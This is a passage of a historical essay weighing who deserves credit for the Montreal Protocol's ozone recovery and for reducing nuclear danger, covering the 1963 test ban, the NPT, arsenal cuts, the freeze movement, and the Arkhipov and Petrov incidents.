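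By then, DuPont was likely to face American rules even without a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984, and the settlement gave the agency until 1987 to decide what to do about CFCs. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's European competitors too.

DuPont needed the treaty's rules to make substitutes for CFCs profitable. The company had neglected its research for years, and the substitutes it knew about cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. This order of events doesn't fit very well with some critics' conclusion that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had profitable substitutes waiting.

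DuPont still opposed a complete ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that it would go on making CFCs. On 15 March the International Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969 over the latitudes that include most of North America and Europe. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop production. The Protocol, signed six months earlier, required only a 50 percent cut, so it was the new measurements that persuaded DuPont to give up CFCs altogether.

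### What the 1987 text would have achieved alone

The original Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their halon consumption from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten more years, and could increase their use up to that level in the meantime. China and India together had almost 1.9 billion people, so they could have used about 560,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world consumed in 1986.

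Even a worldwide cut of 50 percent would have left chlorine levels rising, because CFCs last so long. CFC-12, one of the two main types, has a lifetime of more than 100 years. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a gas and loses 1 unit a year, while industry adds 6, so the stock grows by 5 units a year. If industry halves its emissions to 3 units, the stock still grows by 2. Industry has to cut emissions by five sixths to stop the growth, and by more to reverse it.

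The table is based on projections of how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine the stratosphere would contain under each version of the rules. The projections come from *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, a companion to the official scientific assessments. HCFCs are CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone.

| Rules | Main requirements for richer countries | Projected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere |
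|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | About ten times the 1980 level by the mid-2050s |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998, freeze halons | Keeps rising, but reaches high levels a decade or more later |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | Rises more slowly |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, then HCFCs by 2030 | Starts to fall |
| Later changes, 1995–2007 | End methyl bromide by 2005 and nearly all HCFCs by 2020 | Falls sooner to the 1980 level |

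According to these projections, the protocol as agreed in 1987 would only have delayed the damage, and the parties did not agree to measures strong enough to reverse it until 1992.

Harry Slaper and colleagues made a similar comparison for skin cancer in 1996. They projected that by 2100 the rate would quadruple with no restrictions and double under the 1987 text. Under the Copenhagen rules, it would peak at about 10 percent above normal around 2060. By this measure, the 1987 text did somewhat more than the chlorine projections suggest, since it removed two thirds of the increase expected by 2100. But skin cancer rates would still have been rising at the end of the century.

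### How the parties made the rules stricter

The negotiators of 1987 expected to revisit the treaty, and they wrote it so that later meetings could change it quickly. Member countries can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list by an "adjustment", which binds all of them six months after official notice without any parliament having to ratify it. They have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if they can't. The 1987 text also required that majority to account for at least half of the member countries' consumption of the controlled chemicals.

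Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it and can be much slower. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that hardly affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The agreement took seven years to negotiate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and ten years later 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. If each earlier deadline had needed ratification too, some countries would probably still have been following the 1987 schedule well into the 1990s.

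Article 6 of the Protocol requires panels of experts to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) was the tenth major scientific review, and about 230 scientists from 30 countries helped write and review it. Its chronology lists adjustments or amendments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2016, and in most cases a new scientific report had come out within the previous two years. Governments therefore argued about deadlines using a common set of findings that their own scientists had helped write.

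The treaty also put pressure on countries to join by restricting trade with non-members. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and they later had to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer customers left. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics and had its own plans for CFC production, is the usual example of a country that joined partly for this reason. How much the threat mattered overall is hard to measure, because the penalty is never imposed on countries that join to avoid it.

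China and India wanted money as well, and did not join the protocol until richer countries had agreed in London in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. That agreement led to the Multilateral Fund, which is still running. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their meeting in November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

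### A world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known simulation of what the treaty prevented. Their model calculated the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds together, so ozone loss could change the winds and the winds could affect the ozone in turn. They assumed that nobody ever regulated CFCs and that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year.

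That world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67 percent by 2065. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that now destroy ozone over Antarctica. Extending the trend from the 1980s would not have predicted this collapse. By 2060, the power of summer sunlight to burn skin in the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled.

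In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated what the treaty had already achieved. They ran their model with the actual winds and temperatures of recent years and changed only the chemicals, which they assumed would have grown by 3 percent a year without the Protocol. The Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013. In the unusually cold spring of 2011, a deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic, and the loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15 percent. These results depend much less on long-range assumptions than Newman's, because they cover only about 25 years of growth.

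Both teams may have given the treaty too much credit. Newman's simulation assumed no regulation of any kind, so it also removed the spray-can bans of the 1970s, which came before the Protocol. Growth of 3 percent a year for decades would also have required governments to do nothing while skin cancer and crop losses increased. The 2022 assessment calls unchecked growth of 3 to 3.5 percent a year an "extreme scenario". Long before 2065, voters in the richer countries would surely have demanded a ban, even without a treaty. But by then, the CFCs already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for the rest of the century. The simulations are therefore strong evidence of how dangerous it was to do nothing, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if the talks in Montreal had failed.

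### Did the treaty only confirm cuts already under way?

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the Protocol's importance was largely symbolic because it mostly wrote down what governments were ready to do anyway. They looked at how much 61 countries reduced their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the first limits could have had much effect. Many had already cut emissions by well over what the treaty required. Richer countries tended to cut more, as one would expect if each country was choosing the amount of protection it wanted for itself.

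The EPA's figures support their case. In 1988 the agency estimated that the Protocol would bring the United States benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it hardly needed a treaty to persuade it to act.

But the timing of the cuts weakens the argument. Governments negotiated the Protocol in 1986 and 1987 and signed it midway through the period Murdoch and Sandler studied. A company that expects a limit in 1989 may start switching in 1988, much as carmakers improved their cars before the first federal standards. The early cuts may therefore have been an effect of the treaty. They were also cheap, because replacing a spray-can propellant is much easier than finding a new fluid for every refrigerator in the world. Nothing countries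 did before 1989 shows that they would have taken that harder step on their own.

The evidence is weakest for developing countries. In 1986 they used about 15 percent of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing fast. At 7 percent a year, it would have exceeded the 1986 world total in 28 years, even if every rich country had stopped using CFCs. Some of that growth would not have happened, because manufacturers in poorer countries would have copied richer countries' new equipment. But CFCs were cheap and the factories already existed, so without the fund or the trade measures many manufacturers would have had little reason to change.

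The economist Eugenie Dugoua later tested a related belief, that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available. She counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned molecules that could replace CFCs, and compared them with those on hazardous air pollutants that the Protocol didn't cover. The two groups followed similar trends before 1987, but afterwards work on the CFC substitutes grew several-fold relative to work on the other chemicals. Chemists had known of many of the substitute molecules for decades, but nobody had worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to build a compressor that would run on them.

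The comparison would mislead if something else had made the substitutes more attractive at the same time. The obvious candidates are the discovery of the ozone hole and the 1988 report on ozone loss in the north. Dugoua's method cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the effect of this alarming science. But companies spend heavily on a more expensive refrigerant only if they expect that customers will have to buy it, and in 1987 the treaty was the main reason to expect that.

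Murdoch and Sandler are probably right about the first cuts in the richer countries, and Dugoua's evidence explains how those countries could agree to a complete phase-out so soon afterwards. Most delegates thought a 50 percent cut was ambitious in 1987 but far too small by 1992, partly because companies had spent those five years learning to do without CFCs.

### Negotiators, heads of government and engineers

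Most histories of the Protocol give a leading part to Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the United Nations Environment Programme. When the formal talks stalled, Tolba invited a few heads of delegation to private meetings, where they could speak without committing their governments, and offered his own draft figures for them to debate. Benedick, for the United States, pressed for deep cuts, while the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production. Few people in 1987 combined scientific knowledge, official standing and the trust of developing countries as Tolba did, so he may have been the hardest diplomat to replace.

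President Reagan contributed by refusing to weaken the American position. Several members of his administration tried to reverse that position in the spring of 1987. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred to encourage people to wear hats and sunglasses, which made Hodel's side look ridiculous. Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed, sided with the negotiators in June. If he had sided with Hodel, the Montreal agreement would have been weaker or later. But the EPA still had its court deadline, and members of Congress were already proposing to cut CFCs unilaterally and restrict imports from countries that did not, so the delay would probably have been a few years.

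Margaret Thatcher had little to do with the agreement of 1987, when Britain was among the countries resisting deep cuts. Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, changed her position in 1988 and called an international conference on ozone in London in March 1989. In 1990 she hosted the meeting at which the parties agreed to end CFCs and set up the fund. By then, the Trends Panel's findings had led other governments to support stricter terms too. British support made those terms easier to reach, but they probably did not depend on it.

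Far less famous people persuaded governments that a complete phase-out was possible. The technology panel brought together several hundred engineers over the years, many of them from companies that used CFCs and wanted to know how to stop. Electronics firms, for instance, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, partly because American military specifications called for it. Engineers from the armed forces, the EPA and industry ran tests showing that other cleaners worked just as well, and the military changed its rules. AT&T tried a solvent made from orange peel. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, found a way to solder boards so that they needed no cleaning, and reported savings of several times the cost of the change.

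Fire-protection specialists discovered that only a small part of the halon released each year was used to fight fires. Most of the rest came from tests, training and leaks, so they could cut emissions steeply before anyone had invented a substitute. That is why the parties could end halon production in 1994, two years before CFC production, although in 1987 they had agreed only to freeze it.

None of these engineers was indispensable. Another company would have found a better way to solder, and there were several alternatives to orange peel. But new fluorocarbons from companies like DuPont replaced only a minority of CFC use. Users eliminated the rest by changing their processes, switching to water or hydrocarbons, or stopping leaks. This took thousands of separate decisions that diplomats could not have made for them. The work continues on a smaller scale. In July 2026, delegates were still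 discussing the panel's advice on halon in civil aircraft and on propellants for inhalers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

Even *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), which praises the treaty, gives part of the credit to "complementary actions by citizen and corporate leaders".

### The missing CFC-11

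From 2010 the Protocol banned the production of CFCs worldwide for nearly all uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling about half as fast as a few years earlier. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, since 2012. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11, but not enough to explain an increase of that size, so somebody was making it again.

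Campaigners and scientists found the source in different ways. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, contacted foam manufacturers in China and reported that 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and wind models, to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their pre-2012 level.

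Routine measurement revealed the problem, as it had at Halley Bay. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and no government had reported this production. It was partly luck that two stations were downwind of the factories. The 2022 assessment notes that the monitoring network has too many gaps for scientists to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have ended, and that they have found unexplained emissions of several other banned chemicals. In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in developing countries, but could not agree on the arrangements and adopted no decision.

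### The ozone layer in 2026

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Chlorine and bromine levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, and by 2025 they had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. In the 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over most of the rest of the world. The next full report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

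The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of the recovery, because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. WMO (2026) reports that the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone team for many years and simulated the world without the treaty, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

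Outside Antarctica the evidence of recovery is weaker. Ozone is increasing in the upper stratosphere, but nobody has yet observed the small rise that models predict in the lower stratosphere. The measured fall in chlorine is therefore much better established than the rise in ozone that should follow it.

The Protocol has always exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because the negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the recovery. The delay could reach seven years in the middle latitudes, according to Refindustry's report on the paper, *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026). The parties could close this gap in the rules, but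 only by agreeing to do so.

### One treaty and many steps

The Montreal Protocol did not save the ozone layer in one step. Under the text that governments signed in 1987, chlorine would have kept rising, and it was projected to fall only after the agreements of 1990 and 1992. Those agreements needed new measurements, a fund for poorer countries and engineers who could show that factories didn't need CFCs.

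The treaty was still decisive in extending the cuts beyond rich countries. Without it, the United States and a few other rich countries would probably have cut their own CFCs at about the same time, and a weaker agreement might have followed within five or ten years, but it is much less likely that China, India and more than a hundred other countries would have stopped by 2010. The negotiators' most valuable decision in 1987 was to make the rules easy to tighten, since the 50 percent cut they agreed on was out of date within three years.

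## Who reduced the danger from nuclear weapons?

Nobody can measure the danger of nuclear war the way chemists measure chlorine in the stratosphere, so most writers on the subject judge success by three other things. Governments own far fewer nuclear warheads than they did forty years ago, only nine countries have any, and no country has used one in war since August 1945. Each of these could have happened without the others. For example, the United States and Russia could have cut their arsenals while ten more countries built their first bomb. Yet people often treat the three as a single achievement and credit it to either statesmen or the peace movement.

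| Outcome | Earlier level or forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the world | More than 70,000 in the mid-1980s | 12,187 at the start of 2026 |
| Countries with nuclear weapons | 4 in early 1963, with up to 25 forecast for the 1970s | 9 |
| Nuclear weapons used in war | 2, both in August 1945 | None since |

The warhead figures, which show a fall of more than 80 percent, come from L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026), a news report on an annual count. The forecast comes from *The President's News Conference* of March 1963, in which Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1975, or seven counting India, which had tested a device the year before and called it peaceful.

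Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline, though. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if the talks failed. Other forecasts of the time were also too high. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, the political scientist William Potter (2010) cites a 1957 American intelligence estimate that named ten leading candidates for the bomb and forecast that Sweden would produce its first weapons in about 1961. Sweden never built any. Forecasters tended to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one, so part of the gap between forecast and outcome comes from their mistake rather than from any treaty.

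### The test ban of 1963

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima explosion, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris. Radiation contributed to one crew member's death. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout reached people far from the test sites. *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), by the historian Paul Boyer, reports that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that in 1959 American wheat and milk contained strontium-90, which collects in bones.

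All three countries stopped testing in late 1958 and began talks on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allows them underground.

The events of 1963, taken alone, seem to give the credit to the leaders. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war. In June 1963 Kennedy called for a fresh effort on a test ban in a speech that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Within two months they had a treaty. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, note that Washington had proposed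 a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and that Khrushchev had rejected it until the late spring of 1963. The treaty therefore required him to change his mind. He probably did so partly because of his quarrel with China, which was about to test its own bomb and which the treaty would isolate.

Others credit people outside government. The chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, according to Oxford University Press (2013). On 1 November 1961, women across the United States held a one-day strike for peace. Organisers put the number at 50,000 in 60 cities, but the movement's own historian could not confirm this. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that the women's group, the campaign group SANE and Pauling, rather than the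 government's arms control officials, had persuaded Kennedy.

Researchers in St. Louis collected children's milk teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Their first results, published in 1961, already showed the level rising and could have influenced the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the research as an effective way to draw attention to testing. It cites the best-known result, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That result cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their milk teeth until about 1969.

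Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case for crediting the disarmament movement in *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), a three-volume history based on the files of peace groups and governments in many countries. He quotes Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that world opinion was in some ways more powerful than hydrogen bombs. American documents support Wittner on the influence of world opinion. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and wondered whether to accept a pause in testing.

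But officials who worry about public opinion do not always give in to it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, responded to the fallout scare by denying any harm and attacking its critics. Public opinion also did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking the moratorium in 1961. Kennedy's own explanation in March 1963 was mostly about the spread of weapons, and he brought up contamination only afterwards. Wiesner observed Kennedy closely, but he was recalling events several years later and had long favoured arms control.

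Seismologists strongly influenced what kind of test ban it would be. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. New American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. That turned out to be wrong, but it strengthened the demand for inspections on Soviet soil. American negotiators at first wanted 20 inspections a year. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Neither side needed inspectors to detect an explosion in the open air, so a limited ban that still allowed underground tests avoided the dispute.

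Public alarm best explains why governments began talking about a ban and why the treaty dealt with the tests that spread fallout. It does not explain the timing well, since the movement had been strong since 1957. A different pair of leaders might have taken several more years, and that delay could have meant many more tests, since the superpowers had exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone.

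The treaty was mainly a success for public health. Burr and Montford cite a tentative estimate from 2001 that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The treaty had little effect on the three outcomes in the table. China tested a bomb 14 months after the signing, underground tests became routine, and the American arsenal kept growing until 1967. The peace movement shrank, partly because the treaty had removed the danger of fallout in people's milk.

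### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain anyone?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. In return they promise to work toward disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect their nuclear sites. Argentina, which did not join until 1995, called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

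More than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has left. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* says that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. This alone doesn't show that the treaty stopped countries from building weapons, because it would also be true if the countries that joined had never wanted them.

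Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first used observable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year. Then they paired members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. They estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in any one year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

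CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but explains why it may still be wrong. Some governments joined gladly because they had no interest in the bomb. Others wanted one, joined under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made building it too difficult. The treaty made a difference only in the second group, and researchers cannot tell the groups apart, because a government that secretly wants a bomb will claim that it doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still account for much of the gap between 67 and 11.

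Of the 13 earlier studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Philipp Bleek, whose work Potter summarises, found that members were just as likely as other countries to start a weapons programme but less likely to finish it. One would expect this if inspections and the fear of exposure matter more than the promise itself.

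Historians who study individual countries tend to be more sceptical. Jacques Hymans thinks the treaty looks successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". Etel Solingen examined nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that gave up the bomb had decided to do so before ratifying the treaty. She thinks governments that wanted foreign trade and investment had good reasons of their own to avoid a weapons programme. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar found that countries joined sooner if they had few enemies or would have struggled to build a bomb anyway. Potter's own research on Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up, also led him to regard the treaty as secondary.

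Some treaty members clearly did want weapons. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 and worked toward a bomb in secret. International inspectors noticed irregularities in the 1970s, and the United States, on which Taiwan depended for its defence, made it stop. The United States made it stop again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist had passed information to the CIA. South Korea also had a secret programme in the 1970s, which it gave up after American threats. In both cases the pressure came from the United States, though the treaty gave it a rule to cite. Bell and Anderson (2023) argue that American policy of this kind helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it is becoming less effective as American power and legitimacy decline.

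The timing is also a problem, as it was with the 1966 car safety law. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of countries with nuclear weapons activities began to fall after 1960, eight years before governments signed the treaty. They partly credit a United Nations resolution calling for such an agreement, which Ireland proposed in 1961. The treaty probably did stop a few countries from finishing a bomb, and it reassured others that their neighbours were not building one. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate of a sixfold difference is more likely too high than too low. Of the countries that could have built a bomb but didn't, most had decided for themselves that it was not worth having.

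### Who cut the arsenals?

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. By 1985 it had fallen by a quarter, mostly because the armed forces replaced old weapons, such as nuclear anti-aircraft missiles, with fewer, more accurate ones. The Soviet Union built warheads faster than the United States retired them, so the world total rose until 1986. The main question about the decline since then is why the Soviet Union stopped its buildup.

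Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and that October he and Ronald Reagan came close to agreeing on something similar in Reykjavik. The talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence system in space. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States and let American inspectors in, which Khrushchev had refused to do on any scale. The first treaty to cut long-range weapons, START, followed in July 1991.

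The fastest cuts came without a treaty. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and officials in Washington began to worry about who controlled thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across a collapsing country. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles from abroad, destroy them, and take short-range weapons off its ships. He invited Gorbachev to do the same, and Gorbachev did so eight days later. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992. Germany had already reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many of these weapons had lost their purpose and would probably have gone within a decade, but Bush acted while Moscow still had a government able to respond.

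Cutting the arsenals also meant taking tens of thousands of bombs apart. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in a newspaper article that the United States buy the uranium from Soviet warheads as fuel for power stations. The United States and Russia agreed to this in 1993, and over the next twenty years American reactors used uranium from the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads.

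### The freeze movement and the scientists

In June 1982 around a million people demonstrated in New York, many of them calling for both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. That autumn, voters in eight states approved the freeze proposal in referendums. Reagan opposed it, and Congress never enacted it.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf combined statistics with case studies of American decisions to open arms talks, and concluded only that such protests made governments more willing to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan's officials were in no hurry to discuss long-range weapons. By May 1982, with the freeze campaign spreading and members of Congress taking it up, Reagan had proposed talks, which began the following month. The timing fits Knopf's argument well. He had declassified files for the Eisenhower years, but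 for Reagan he relied largely on interviews, memoirs and the public record. The talks had produced no agreement to cut warheads when the Soviet side walked out at the end of 1983.

Wittner goes further and argues that the movement changed Reagan's policy. He cites later statements by insiders, including Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled taking the freeze seriously because it threatened congressional support for new weapons. He also cites the memoirs of George Shultz, the secretary of state. In Shultz's account, Reagan suggested in October 1983 that if arms control remained a political issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

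Critics reply, with good reason, that Reagan hated nuclear weapons before the freeze campaign existed, and that he won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), agrees that Reagan's policy softened before Gorbachev came to power, but she attributes this largely to his alarm at how close the two sides seemed to have come to war in the autumn of 1983. The movement probably made it politically easier for Reagan to act on views he already held, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Moscow agreed.

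In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista uses memoirs, interviews and Soviet archives opened in the 1990s to argue that Soviet scientists picked up ideas from foreign colleagues, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, and passed them on to their leaders. One of these scientists was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. After Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, Velikhov arranged for American seismologists from the Natural Resources Defense Council to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. This private agreement showed that Moscow would accept the kind of monitoring over which the 1963 talks had failed. Evangelista also explains why a few scientists could matter so much in a dictatorship. The leader was hard to reach, but once convinced could change policy without winning over a parliament.

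Memoranda in the archives contain the scientists' arguments, which is better evidence than most movements have, but it doesn't prove that Gorbachev would have acted differently without them. In February 1987, for example, he agreed to a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, even though Reagan would not give up missile defence. Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist, had just publicly recommended separating the two issues, but Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest aides, had recommended the same thing in a private memorandum. Gorbachev also chose which advisers to listen to; his predecessors had known some of the same scientists and kept building missiles.

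Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline was pushing the Soviet Union to retreat from the Cold War whatever its leaders believed. They are probably right that Moscow needed relief from military spending, but that need explains the withdrawal of troops from Europe better than it explains the nuclear cuts, because warheads are cheap to keep compared with armies. Russia in the 1990s was far poorer than the Soviet Union had been and still kept thousands of warheads, and North Korea has built an arsenal with one of the smallest economies in Asia.

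Of the people who reduced the nuclear danger, Gorbachev would therefore have been the hardest to replace. The other plausible candidates for leader in 1985 were conventional party officials, and it is hard to imagine any of them offering to destroy twice as many missiles as the United States. Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders matter most in autocracies is consistent with this, although it concerns economic growth. The scientists gave Gorbachev workable proposals, and the protesters helped make the American president ready to talk.

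### What Arkhipov and Petrov decided

Two Soviet officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, are each known as the man who saved the world. If either description is accurate, the third outcome in the table depended on one person's judgement on one day.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The crew had been under water for hours in extreme heat and had no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, said that a war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said that Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after talking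 to the political officer and to Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

Orlov described a conversation with no vote, whereas in popular versions three officers had to vote and Arkhipov alone voted no. In Arkhipov's own account, given in 1997, a year before he died, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with blinding lights and fired near it, and a captain could easily have thought he was under attack, dived and fired back. The two accounts may describe different moments of the same night, but both are recollections from decades later, and no 1962 document open to historians settles what Arkhipov said.

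It is also unclear how close Savitsky came to firing. Soviet rules required permission from Moscow, but some of the officers remembered being told before they sailed that they could use the torpedo if the Americans attacked them. Nothing on the torpedo would have physically stopped them from firing it. But two other Soviet submarines with the same weapon had to surface near American ships a few days later, and neither captain fired. Even if B-59 had sunk an American ship, Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond. He had already declined to attack after a missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba that same day, but losing a ship and its crew to a nuclear weapon would have been much harder to leave unanswered.

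Petrov was the duty officer at a warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to judge whether the alarm was real and tell his superiors, and he told them it was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

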